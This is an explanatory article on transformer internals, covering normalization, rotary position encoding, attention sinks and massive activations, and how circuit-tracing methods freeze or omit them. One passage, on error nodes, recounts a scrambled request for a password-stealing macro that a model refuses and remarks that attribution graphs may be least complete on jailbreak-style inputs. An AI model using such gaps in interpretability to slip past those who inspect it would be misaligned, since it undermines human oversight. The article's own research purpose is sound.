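# Normalization, attention sinks, massive activations and position encoding as blind spots of transformer interpretability

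## The parts of a transformer and how circuits are traced through them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every position, a score for each token that could come next. Training sets its weights, often billions of them, but provides no description of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by studying the network's internal computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

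Tracing usually produces a circuit, a small diagram of the components that together produce one behavior. Most of its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information held at a single token. A transformer also has normalization layers that rescale vectors, a rotation that encodes position, and a rule that attention weights must sum to one, which sends much of the attention to tokens that carry little meaning. Circuit diagrams seldom give these parts their own nodes.

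### One token's way through a decoder

This section follows the last word of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which we can treat as one token, through a transformer. The design described here is that of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. It strongly influenced later open families such as Qwen and Mistral, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in full.

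A lookup table first turns the token into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096. The embedding is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every later block adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one block adds stays there for all later blocks to read unless one of them cancels it.

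Each layer has an attention block and then an MLP block, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks. All of them follow the same rule. If $h_i$ is the residual-stream vector before block $i$, and $F_i$ is what the block computes, then

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Normalize}(h_i)).$$

In the pre-norm design, the block works on a normalized copy of the stream, while the stream itself stays unnormalized. Early transformers instead normalized at the output of each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In a pre-norm model, nothing resets the length (the norm) of the stream between blocks.

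Two versions of the normalization step are in common use. LayerNorm, which the GPT-2 models use, computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's own entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, one number of each per coordinate, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, the Llama version, drops the mean and usually the bias:

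$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because of its rescaling and does not need the mean subtraction. In the paper's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model.

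Back to the word "in". In the attention block, each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by three matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad \mathrm{out}_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j\Big)W_O.$$

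The first formula is softmax attention, where $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. A head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Tower" and so carry information about the landmark to the position where the model predicts a city. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream.

The MLP block normalizes the updated stream again. It multiplies the result by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width $d$. Llama's variant multiplies two such projections together, one of which acts as a gate. An MLP processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax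 turns these scores into probabilities, and " Paris" gets the highest one if the model answers correctly.

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. If there were no normalization between that vector and the unembedding, the score for " Paris" would split exactly into one contribution per component. Ferrando and colleagues write the scores as such a sum, and their formula omits the final normalization.

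### Position as a rotation

The product $q_i\cdot k_j$ does not, on its own, encode the positions of the two tokens. GPT-2 solves this by adding a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream carries position along with everything else. Llama uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position.

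One pair is enough to see how it works. Let the pair turn at speed $g$, so that a token at position $m$ gets the rotation

$$R(mg)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos mg&-\sin mg\\ \sin mg&\cos mg\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of the rotated query pair at position $m$ and the rotated key pair at position $n$ is then

$$\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\big(\varphi+(m-n)g\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two before any rotation. Only the distance $m-n$ is left. Positions 5 and 3 give the same score as positions 105 and 103.

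The pairs rotate at very different speeds. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) give 1 radian per token for the fastest pair and about 1/10,000 of a radian for the slowest in the standard setting. Llama 3 raises the constant that sets these speeds from 10,000 to 500,000. Suppose the query and key pairs are both $(1,0)$ before rotation. At the fastest speed, their dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, −0.42 at two and 0.96 at six. At the slowest speed, it is still 0.995 at a thousand tokens. A head can therefore use the fast pairs to pick out an exact offset and the slow pairs to compare content with little regard to distance.

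A rotation does not change a vector's length, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and RoPE does not change the value vectors. It also adds no position vector to the residual stream, so someone who studies only what the components write there will find no RoPE term.

### What folds into the weights

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by the gain, and adds the bias. When interpretability software loads a model, it routinely folds three of these steps into neighboring weights, which doesn't change the model's output.

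The gain and the bias go forward. A linear map with some weights $W$ and bias $b$ always follows the normalization, and if $\hat x$ is the centered and divided vector, then

$$(\hat x\odot\gamma+\beta)W+b=\hat x\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W\big)+(\beta W+b).$$

The right-hand side is also a linear map, with new weights and a new bias. Folding preserves the effect of the old parameters. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, the folded bias of the final normalization gives each vocabulary token a bonus or penalty that does not depend on the prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that this value tends to be most negative for tokens with long unembedding vectors. Many of these tokens are rare, and they include the glitch tokens, which hardly occur in training text.

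The mean subtraction can be folded into the earlier weights. It is a linear operation that removes a vector's component along one fixed direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. We can therefore change the weights of every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has mean zero. The embedding needs its own centering step, as *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) points out. Every vector added to the stream then has mean zero, so their sum does too, and the subtraction has no effect. This reduces every LayerNorm in a pre-norm transformer to RMSNorm, because the two formulas agree on vectors with mean zero.

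### Why the division stays

No fixed matrix can do the division in LayerNorm and RMSNorm, because the divisor is computed from the vector being normalized. Doubling a vector doubles a matrix's output, but it also doubles the divisor, since $\mathrm{RMS}(2x)=2\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so the normalized vector doesn't change. Elhage and colleagues explain that batch normalization, an older method, divides by a fixed estimate once training is over, so the whole layer can be folded away.

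A four-coordinate example shows both properties (with the gain set to 1). The vector $(3,4,0,0)$ has a root mean square of $\sqrt{25/4}=2.5$, so RMSNorm returns $(1.2,\,1.6,\,0,\,0)$. Doubling the vector to $(6,8,0,0)$ doubles the root mean square to 5, so the output is the same and the overall scale is lost. If some component instead adds 12 to the third coordinate of $(3,4,0,0)$, the root mean square becomes 6.5 and RMSNorm returns roughly $(0.46,\,0.62,\,1.85,\,0)$. The first coordinate of the output falls by more than half, although no component changed the first coordinate of the input. Trained models contain far more lopsided vectors, in which single values, called massive activations, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

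Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that, through this shared scale, each component affects almost every component downstream. Two heads that write to completely separate directions and look independent in the weights still change each other's influence.

The length of the residual stream vector also matters, even though each block reads a normalized copy. The block adds its output to the original, unnormalized vector, and the same output changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. The current length therefore partly determines how much later blocks can change the vector's direction.

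### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Softmax also has a shared denominator. It divides each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the attention weights are positive and add up to one. If a head compares its query with two tokens and both scores are 0, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If both scores are −10, indicating two poor matches, the weights are the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. No set of finite scores therefore lets a head attend to none of the tokens.

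A head that has nothing useful to add at some position can still keep its output close to zero by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is nearly zero. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token often has such a value vector, and surplus attention goes there. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a measurement on Llama and other widely used models in which, for 98 percent of heads, the first token often receives the largest weight.

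The survey defines sink tokens partly by their lack of information, but they may not be safe to ignore, because a sink's score can act as a threshold for the head even when its value vector contributes almost nothing. For example, if the sink has a score of 8 and two ordinary tokens have scores of 0, the sink takes more than 99.9 percent of the attention weight. If one ordinary token's score rises to 10, that token takes 88 percent.

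### Circuits and the tools for finding them

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or features learned from their activations, and the edges are the flow of information between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse set of components or connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, given a specified intervention and scoring method. Under this second definition, any component that keeps running while the experimenter switches off the rest of the model, as the normalization layers normally do, can help a circuit pass the test without being part of it.

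The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Every node in the published circuit is an attention head.

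Ablation removes a component or replaces its output with a constant, either zero or the component's average output, to see what changes. A related method, resampling, uses the component's output from a different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use, and the resulting damage may then be poor evidence of what the component normally does.

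Activation patching needs a pair of prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the output changes, usually by the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers. Patching every connection separately is slow. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes a faster substitute, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. But a gradient gives only the local slope, and normalization is nonlinear, so the estimate can miss the effect of a large change. At $(3,4,0,0)$, the slope of the first normalized output with respect to the third input is zero, yet raising that input from 0 to 12 cuts the output from 1.2 to 0.46.

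Direct logit attribution multiplies one component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate how much that component raised or lowered a token's score. It takes the final normalization denominator from the actual run and treats it as a constant, a shortcut called freezing.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now build circuits from learned features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. A transcoder uses sparse features to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP, as it does in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). *Circuit Tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, uses a transcoder variant that spans several layers to draw graphs of how an 18-layer language model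 handles particular prompts. Both kinds of transcoder replace only the MLPs, so attention patterns and normalization have to be obtained separately.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021, "We also ignore layer normalization," a reasonable simplification because the algebra is much harder with it. A circuit diagram loses little by leaving out normalization, attention sinks and position rotations if they only keep numbers in a workable range and give the heads token positions. But if trained models also use them to set confidence, switch heads off or control refusals, a diagram could be right about every node it contains and still be wrong about why the model behaved as it did.

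## What circuit-tracing methods hold fixed

Circuit tracing can leave out part of a model's computation in three ways. The method can freeze a quantity, so that the circuit uses its value without explaining where the value came from. It can put what it fails to explain into an error term, which appears in the diagram but has no interpretation. Or researchers can exclude some tokens earlier, when they choose training data for sparse autoencoders, and then nothing in the diagram marks the gap. Freezing and error terms are explicit steps in building attribution graphs, the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*.

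### How an attribution graph becomes linear

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the learned features active on that prompt, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output scores. Each edge gives the amount that one node contributed to another. These contributions add up only if every path between two nodes is linear. The nonlinear parts of a transformer are the MLPs, the attention patterns (the weights that each head assigns to earlier tokens) and the normalization denominators.

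Ameisen and colleagues start with the MLPs. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

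JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for the MLPs and runs attention and normalization as usual. Its top token matches the original model's on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test set contains only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on the easy tokens it excludes.

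A model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular output, so circuit tracing next builds a local replacement model for a single prompt. This model freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values they took in the original model on that prompt. It also adds back what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, in the form of constant error nodes. Its activations and output scores match the original's exactly, but they would match even if the transcoder were poor, because larger error nodes would make up the difference.

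Everything between two features is now linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ sums over all paths from one to the other, through the residual stream and through heads with frozen attention weights. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning step keeps roughly a tenth of the nodes and about 80 percent of the explained behavior.

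### Reasons for freezing

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators makes attribution well defined. If they could vary, one feature's contribution would depend on all the other features, and no single number could describe an edge. Freezing attention also separates the question of what information moves between tokens, given where the heads attend, from the question of why they attend there. An attribution graph shows only what moves. Elhage and colleagues made the same split in 2021.

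Other groups have adopted the same convention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention patterns and normalization factors in Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes both images and text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same using circuit-tracer, a software library for building these graphs, and notes that the resulting direct effects are exact but leave out each feature's effect on attention patterns. They are exact only for the model with these values frozen. If a feature changes one of the frozen values, the real effect of removing that feature can be quite different.

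The case for freezing normalization is partly practical. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compared gradient estimates with real activation patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were accurate for single heads and most layer outputs, but inaccurate for the first MLP and whole residual-stream vectors. Nanda had expected the residual-stream estimates to be almost perfect near the last layer, where little computation remains, and traced their failure there to LayerNorm.

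RMSNorm turns the vector $(3,4,0,0)$ into $(1.2,1.6,0,0)$. If we patch in $(0,0,3,4)$, the correct output is $(0,0,1.2,1.6)$, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives $(1.2,1.6,1.2,1.6)$. The gradient of a normalization step is zero along the vector's current direction, so the estimate adds the new entries without removing the old ones. Freezing the denominator at 2.5 gives the correct output, because the two vectors have the same length. Freezing fails when the length changes. For example, doubling $(3,4,0,0)$ leaves the true output unchanged, but the frozen version predicts an output twice as large.

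According to Nanda, freezing LayerNorm is justified only if its nonlinearity plays no real part in the model's computation, and whether it does is an open question. Direct logit attribution relies on the same assumption, and experiments on models retrained without normalization have since measured its error.

### When attention decides the answer

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the interesting part of the computation. They also report that freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and they work through two examples.

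Given a prompt that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Researchers had already explained this behavior in small attention-only models with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Here "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. The attribution graph has edges from the features for "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. It explains less of this behavior than the older methods did, because it does not show that the earlier "Aunt" played any part.

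The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct option. It doesn't explain how the model picked 1945. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that appear to mark the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspect that the features draw the attention of heads at the answer position, but say this account involves significant conjecture.

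The omission is harder to notice when the graph looks reasonable. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues think the word mainly affects attention patterns. If so, its edges are small more because the method doesn't trace influence through attention patterns than because the word is unimportant. Later methods extend the graphs by attributing attention scores to pairs of features.

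### What freezing does to predictions

Suppose a target feature reads a vector after normalization divides it by 4. One source feature contributes 12 before the division and everything else contributes 24, so their edges are 3 and 6, and the total input is 9. If we switch the source off, the graph predicts an input of 6 because it keeps the denominator at 4. But if the source was writing a long vector, the denominator might fall to 3 without it. The other contributions then come to 24/3 = 8, so the input falls by 1 instead of the predicted 3.

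Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the local replacement model departs from the original by perturbing both at a single token and comparing the changes in later layers. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of exactly 0.4, so the predicted change may well be about the right size at that layer. The errors compound over more layers, where the direction gets gradually worse and the size can become catastrophically wrong, especially with larger transcoders.

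The researchers suspect that freezing the normalization denominators causes the errors in size. This is plausible because, in the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also raises later denominators, which shrinks its effect. In the local replacement model, the denominators stay fixed, so this shrinking doesn't occur. Transcoder errors could also compound, and separating the two causes would require a comparison in which only the denominators are unfrozen.

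These numbers don't include the error from freezing attention, because the comparison held attention patterns fixed in the original model too. The experiments that checked individual graphs by suppressing or boosting features also held them fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, under this condition, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly certain to agree with the graph, and that these experiments really test the indirect effects. On 20 prompts, the influence that the graphs assigned to pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs rank effects usefully when attention is fixed, but it doesn't measure how often attention would have changed.

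An attribution graph also keeps the set of active features fixed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on SAEs that keep only the highest-scoring features at each token. In five public pairs of SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. The usual graph, which keeps the original selection, had a median relative error of 0.739 on the main Pythia-70M pair. Reselecting features after adding the predicted changes reduced the error to 0.121.

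Li's derivatives pass through normalization and attention within the layer, and Li proves that the remaining error comes entirely from that layer's curvature. Over one layer of this small model, the fixed selection therefore caused far more error than the nonlinearity of attention, MLP and normalization combined. Although feature predictions improved, the updated features predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the old ones on a subject-verb agreement task.

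### What ends up in error nodes

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7 percent. The effect on a whole graph can be larger, because a path may reach an error node at any step. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", features and tokens account for 80 percent of the inputs to nodes, weighted by importance, but only 61 percent of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens.

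In one example in *Circuit Tracing*, the prompt asks for a macro that finds and steals passwords, with most of the request in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before the response, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to find out what activated those features. *Circuit Tracing* attributes this to the prompt being unlike the transcoder's training text. Many jailbreaks are unusual in the same way, so the graphs may well be least complete on attacks.

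### Tokens that the training data leave out

An error node marks what a tool fails to reconstruct and gives the size of that gap. But if a token is excluded from both the tool's training data and its evaluation, the gap affects neither the graph nor the evaluation score. Many SAE projects exclude the first token of a text, which is often an attention sink.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, excluding start markers, end markers and padding. They masked the same tokens in their main measurements of reconstruction quality. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, leaves the start and end markers out of training, as do *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025). Delisle and Tan (2026),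 in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Gemma Scope 2 excludes the same markers as its predecessor and that Qwen Scope filters out activations with large norms.

Not all papers follow this practice. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses all 128 positions of every sequence from Pythia-70M, and Delisle and Tan exclude only padding by default when they train SAEs. These papers are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common the exclusions are across the field, but public SAE collections for three major families of open models do use such exclusions.

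A practical reason to leave such tokens out is that they can contribute heavily to a squared-error loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that residual-stream vectors at the first position were generally more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. A vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared length, so in a text of about a hundred tokens, the first can matter as much to the loss as all the others combined. The paper also found that SAEs reconstruct the first position very accurately for its size. Yet in the layers with these large norms, replacing the original vectors with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions significantly more at the first position than at others. This fits the paper's hypothesis that the large values matter for later tokens and not for the first token's own prediction.

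Delisle and Tan measured the effect of leaving such vectors out of SAE training. They trained one set of SAEs on all tokens and another without the tokens whose norm exceeded ten times the median. They then ran the language models with each SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations at every token. The table gives the models' prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Model | SAE trained on all tokens | SAE trained without high-norm tokens |
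| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.77 |

For GPT-2, the difference means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, less than a third as much probability with the filtered SAE as with the other one. On ordinary tokens, the filtered SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the others in every model except Qwen, so most of the damage in the other three models probably comes from the few tokens left out of training. Researchers can avoid that damage by keeping the original activations at those tokens, but then the SAE provides no features there, and a circuit built from its features has no node for the attention sink.

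## Theory and toy models of normalization and attention sinks

Proofs and toy models (tiny transformers trained on artificial tasks) can show what normalization and attention sinks are able to compute, but not whether a large model has learned to use them that way. Finding that out requires measurements on the model itself. Several of the theoretical papers also checked their predictions on trained models, with mixed results.

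### Functions that normalization can compute

A two-dimensional example shows how normalization after a linear layer can approximate the sign and absolute value functions. Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor, and the input $(x,y)$ has length 1. If the linear layer multiplies $x$ by 5, normalization turns $x=0.6$ into 0.97 and $x=-0.6$ into −0.97, while 0 stays at 0. This is close to the sign of $x$. If the linear layer instead adds 2 to $x$, normalization turns both $x=1$ and $x=-1$ into 1, and $x=0$ into 0.89. This is a rough absolute value, and a later layer can enlarge the gap between 0.89 and 1.

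Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, use the same kind of fold to solve XOR, the problem of deciding whether two bits $a$ and $b$ differ. No linear function can do this. In their solution, a linear layer computes $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and places it next to the constant 0.5. After normalization, the second coordinate is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{(a-b)^2/2+0.25}},$$

which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0.58 if they differ. Before normalization this coordinate was a constant, so everything it now carries about the bits came from the denominator. An attribution method that freezes the denominator would find that neither bit affected the answer.

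Ni and colleagues prove a much more general result. Given $m$ samples with any assignment of two labels, some network made only of linear layers and LayerNorm classifies all of them correctly. It needs only three neurons per layer and a number of layers proportional to $m$. The construction puts the samples on a line, centers the line midway between two samples of the same class, and normalizes as in the XOR example, which gives both samples the same value. It then repeats this with another pair. The third neuron is needed because mean subtraction removes one dimension. For a thousand samples, such a network could need about a thousand layers, so the theorem is poor evidence that a language model with a few dozen layers does anything similar.

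A more transformer-like use appears in a proof in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A head that attends evenly to $i$ tokens computes averages, so a count $x$ comes out as $x/i$. If the model also has the number $1/i$, it can build a vector from which normalization removes $i$ altogether:

$$\Big(\frac xi,\ \frac1i,\ -\frac xi,\ -\frac1i\Big)\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}.$$

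The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when their counts are equal, so a head could use it to find an earlier position with a matching count. But neighboring counts also give values close to 1. Counts of 3 and 4 give 0.997, and counts of 30 and 31 give 0.9999994, which rounds to 1 in 16-bit precision. A model running at that precision could probably match only small counts this way.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to proofs of this kind, notes that LayerNorm complicates some of them and is essential to others. Normalization can also make a task harder. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small encoder with neither LayerNorm nor softmax counted correctly on inputs larger than any it was trained on. The paper itself proves that softmax attention with a linear readout and no MLP cannot count unless its weights grow with the length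 of the input. The required growth rate depends on where the normalization is placed.

### How LayerNorm changes what a head can select

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, argue that LayerNorm's mean subtraction and its division each help the attention block that follows. (In their analysis, a "key" is the normalized vector itself, and the head's key matrix counts as part of the query.)

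Mean subtraction makes it easy to attend to all tokens equally. It makes every key perpendicular to the all-ones vector $(1,\dots,1)$, so a query along that vector scores zero with every key, and softmax gives every token the same weight. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer model of width 8 to find the most frequent token in a sequence, which it can do by averaging over all tokens equally. The model learned queries close to the all-ones direction. Without mean subtraction, it still learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

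The division, which gives all keys the same length, solves a different problem. Suppose a head has four keys and we want it to pick D:

| Key | Original vector | Score for query (1, 1) | Rescaled to length 1 | Score for query (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 8) | 8 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| C | (−4, −4) | −8 | (−0.71, −0.71) | −1.41 |
| D | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

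Before rescaling, no query can give D the highest score. D equals half of A plus a quarter each of B and C, so for any query $q$,

$$q\cdot D=\tfrac12\,q\cdot A+\tfrac14\,q\cdot B+\tfrac14\,q\cdot C.$$

A key inside the convex hull of the other keys is a weighted average of them, so its dot product with any query can't exceed the largest of theirs. Once all keys have the same length, they lie on a sphere and none is inside the hull of the rest, so the query $(1,1)$ now selects D.

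To test whether this happens in practice, Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model of width 8 on Wikipedia. Without the division, the model's loss was higher and 32 to 51 percent of keys were unselectable, depending on the layer, compared with none when the division was included. They acknowledge that both effects matter mainly in small models like this one, since in thousands of dimensions a vector rarely falls inside the hull of the others. The guarantee is also weaker for an ordinary head, because it compresses its keys to 64 or 128 dimensions, and vectors on a sphere can end up inside the hull of their neighbors after that compression.

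In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) tested whether mean subtraction would remove much in larger models. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector before normalization. The average was about 90 degrees in six of the models, so there was almost no component along that vector to subtract. These six include Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which use RMSNorm and never subtract the mean. The exception was GPT-2 XL, which suggests that the GPT-2 family, used in much circuit work, may not be typical.

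The all-ones direction doesn't seem to be special. Gupta and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with each type of normalization, and in both models the hidden vectors were at the same 90-degree angle to two random directions as to the all-ones vector. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Even a vector of width 4,096 with one massive activation and zeros elsewhere is at 89 degrees to the all-ones vector, so mean subtraction would hardly change it. This helps circuit analysis only a little, because mean subtraction can be folded into the weights anyway and the finding doesn't apply to the division step.

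### Position in the variance of activations

A language model can learn word order without position encoding if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found one possible source of this information. A token's position affects the variance across the coordinates of its attention output, and therefore the length of that vector.

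Their derivation starts from an untrained model. Its weights are small and random, so all attention scores are near zero and a head at position $m$ takes an almost even average of $m$ value vectors. The average of $m$ independent numbers has $1/m$ of the variance of a single one. If the model has width $d$ and weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, each coordinate of the attention output has variance

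$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}.$$

With GPT-2-like settings ($d=768$, $\sigma=0.02$), this is 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00094 at position 100. Neighboring positions become harder to tell apart as $m$ grows.

This signal survives normalization, even though normalization gives all vectors the same length. The attention output is added to the token's own embedding in the residual stream, and the embedding's variance, $\sigma^2$, is the same at every position. Normalization rescales the sum without changing the proportions of its two parts. In the example, the token's embedding supplies 0.4 percent of the variance at position 1, 30 percent at position 100 and 68 percent at position 512. The difference in length before normalization therefore remains afterward as a difference in proportions, which later layers can use.

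Chi and colleagues confirmed that the output of a frozen, untrained model contains position information. They fed the model random vectors and trained a small network to read positions from its output. The small network did better the more layers the model had. They then trained a language model without position encodings on web text. Its lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but the higher layers deviated from it.

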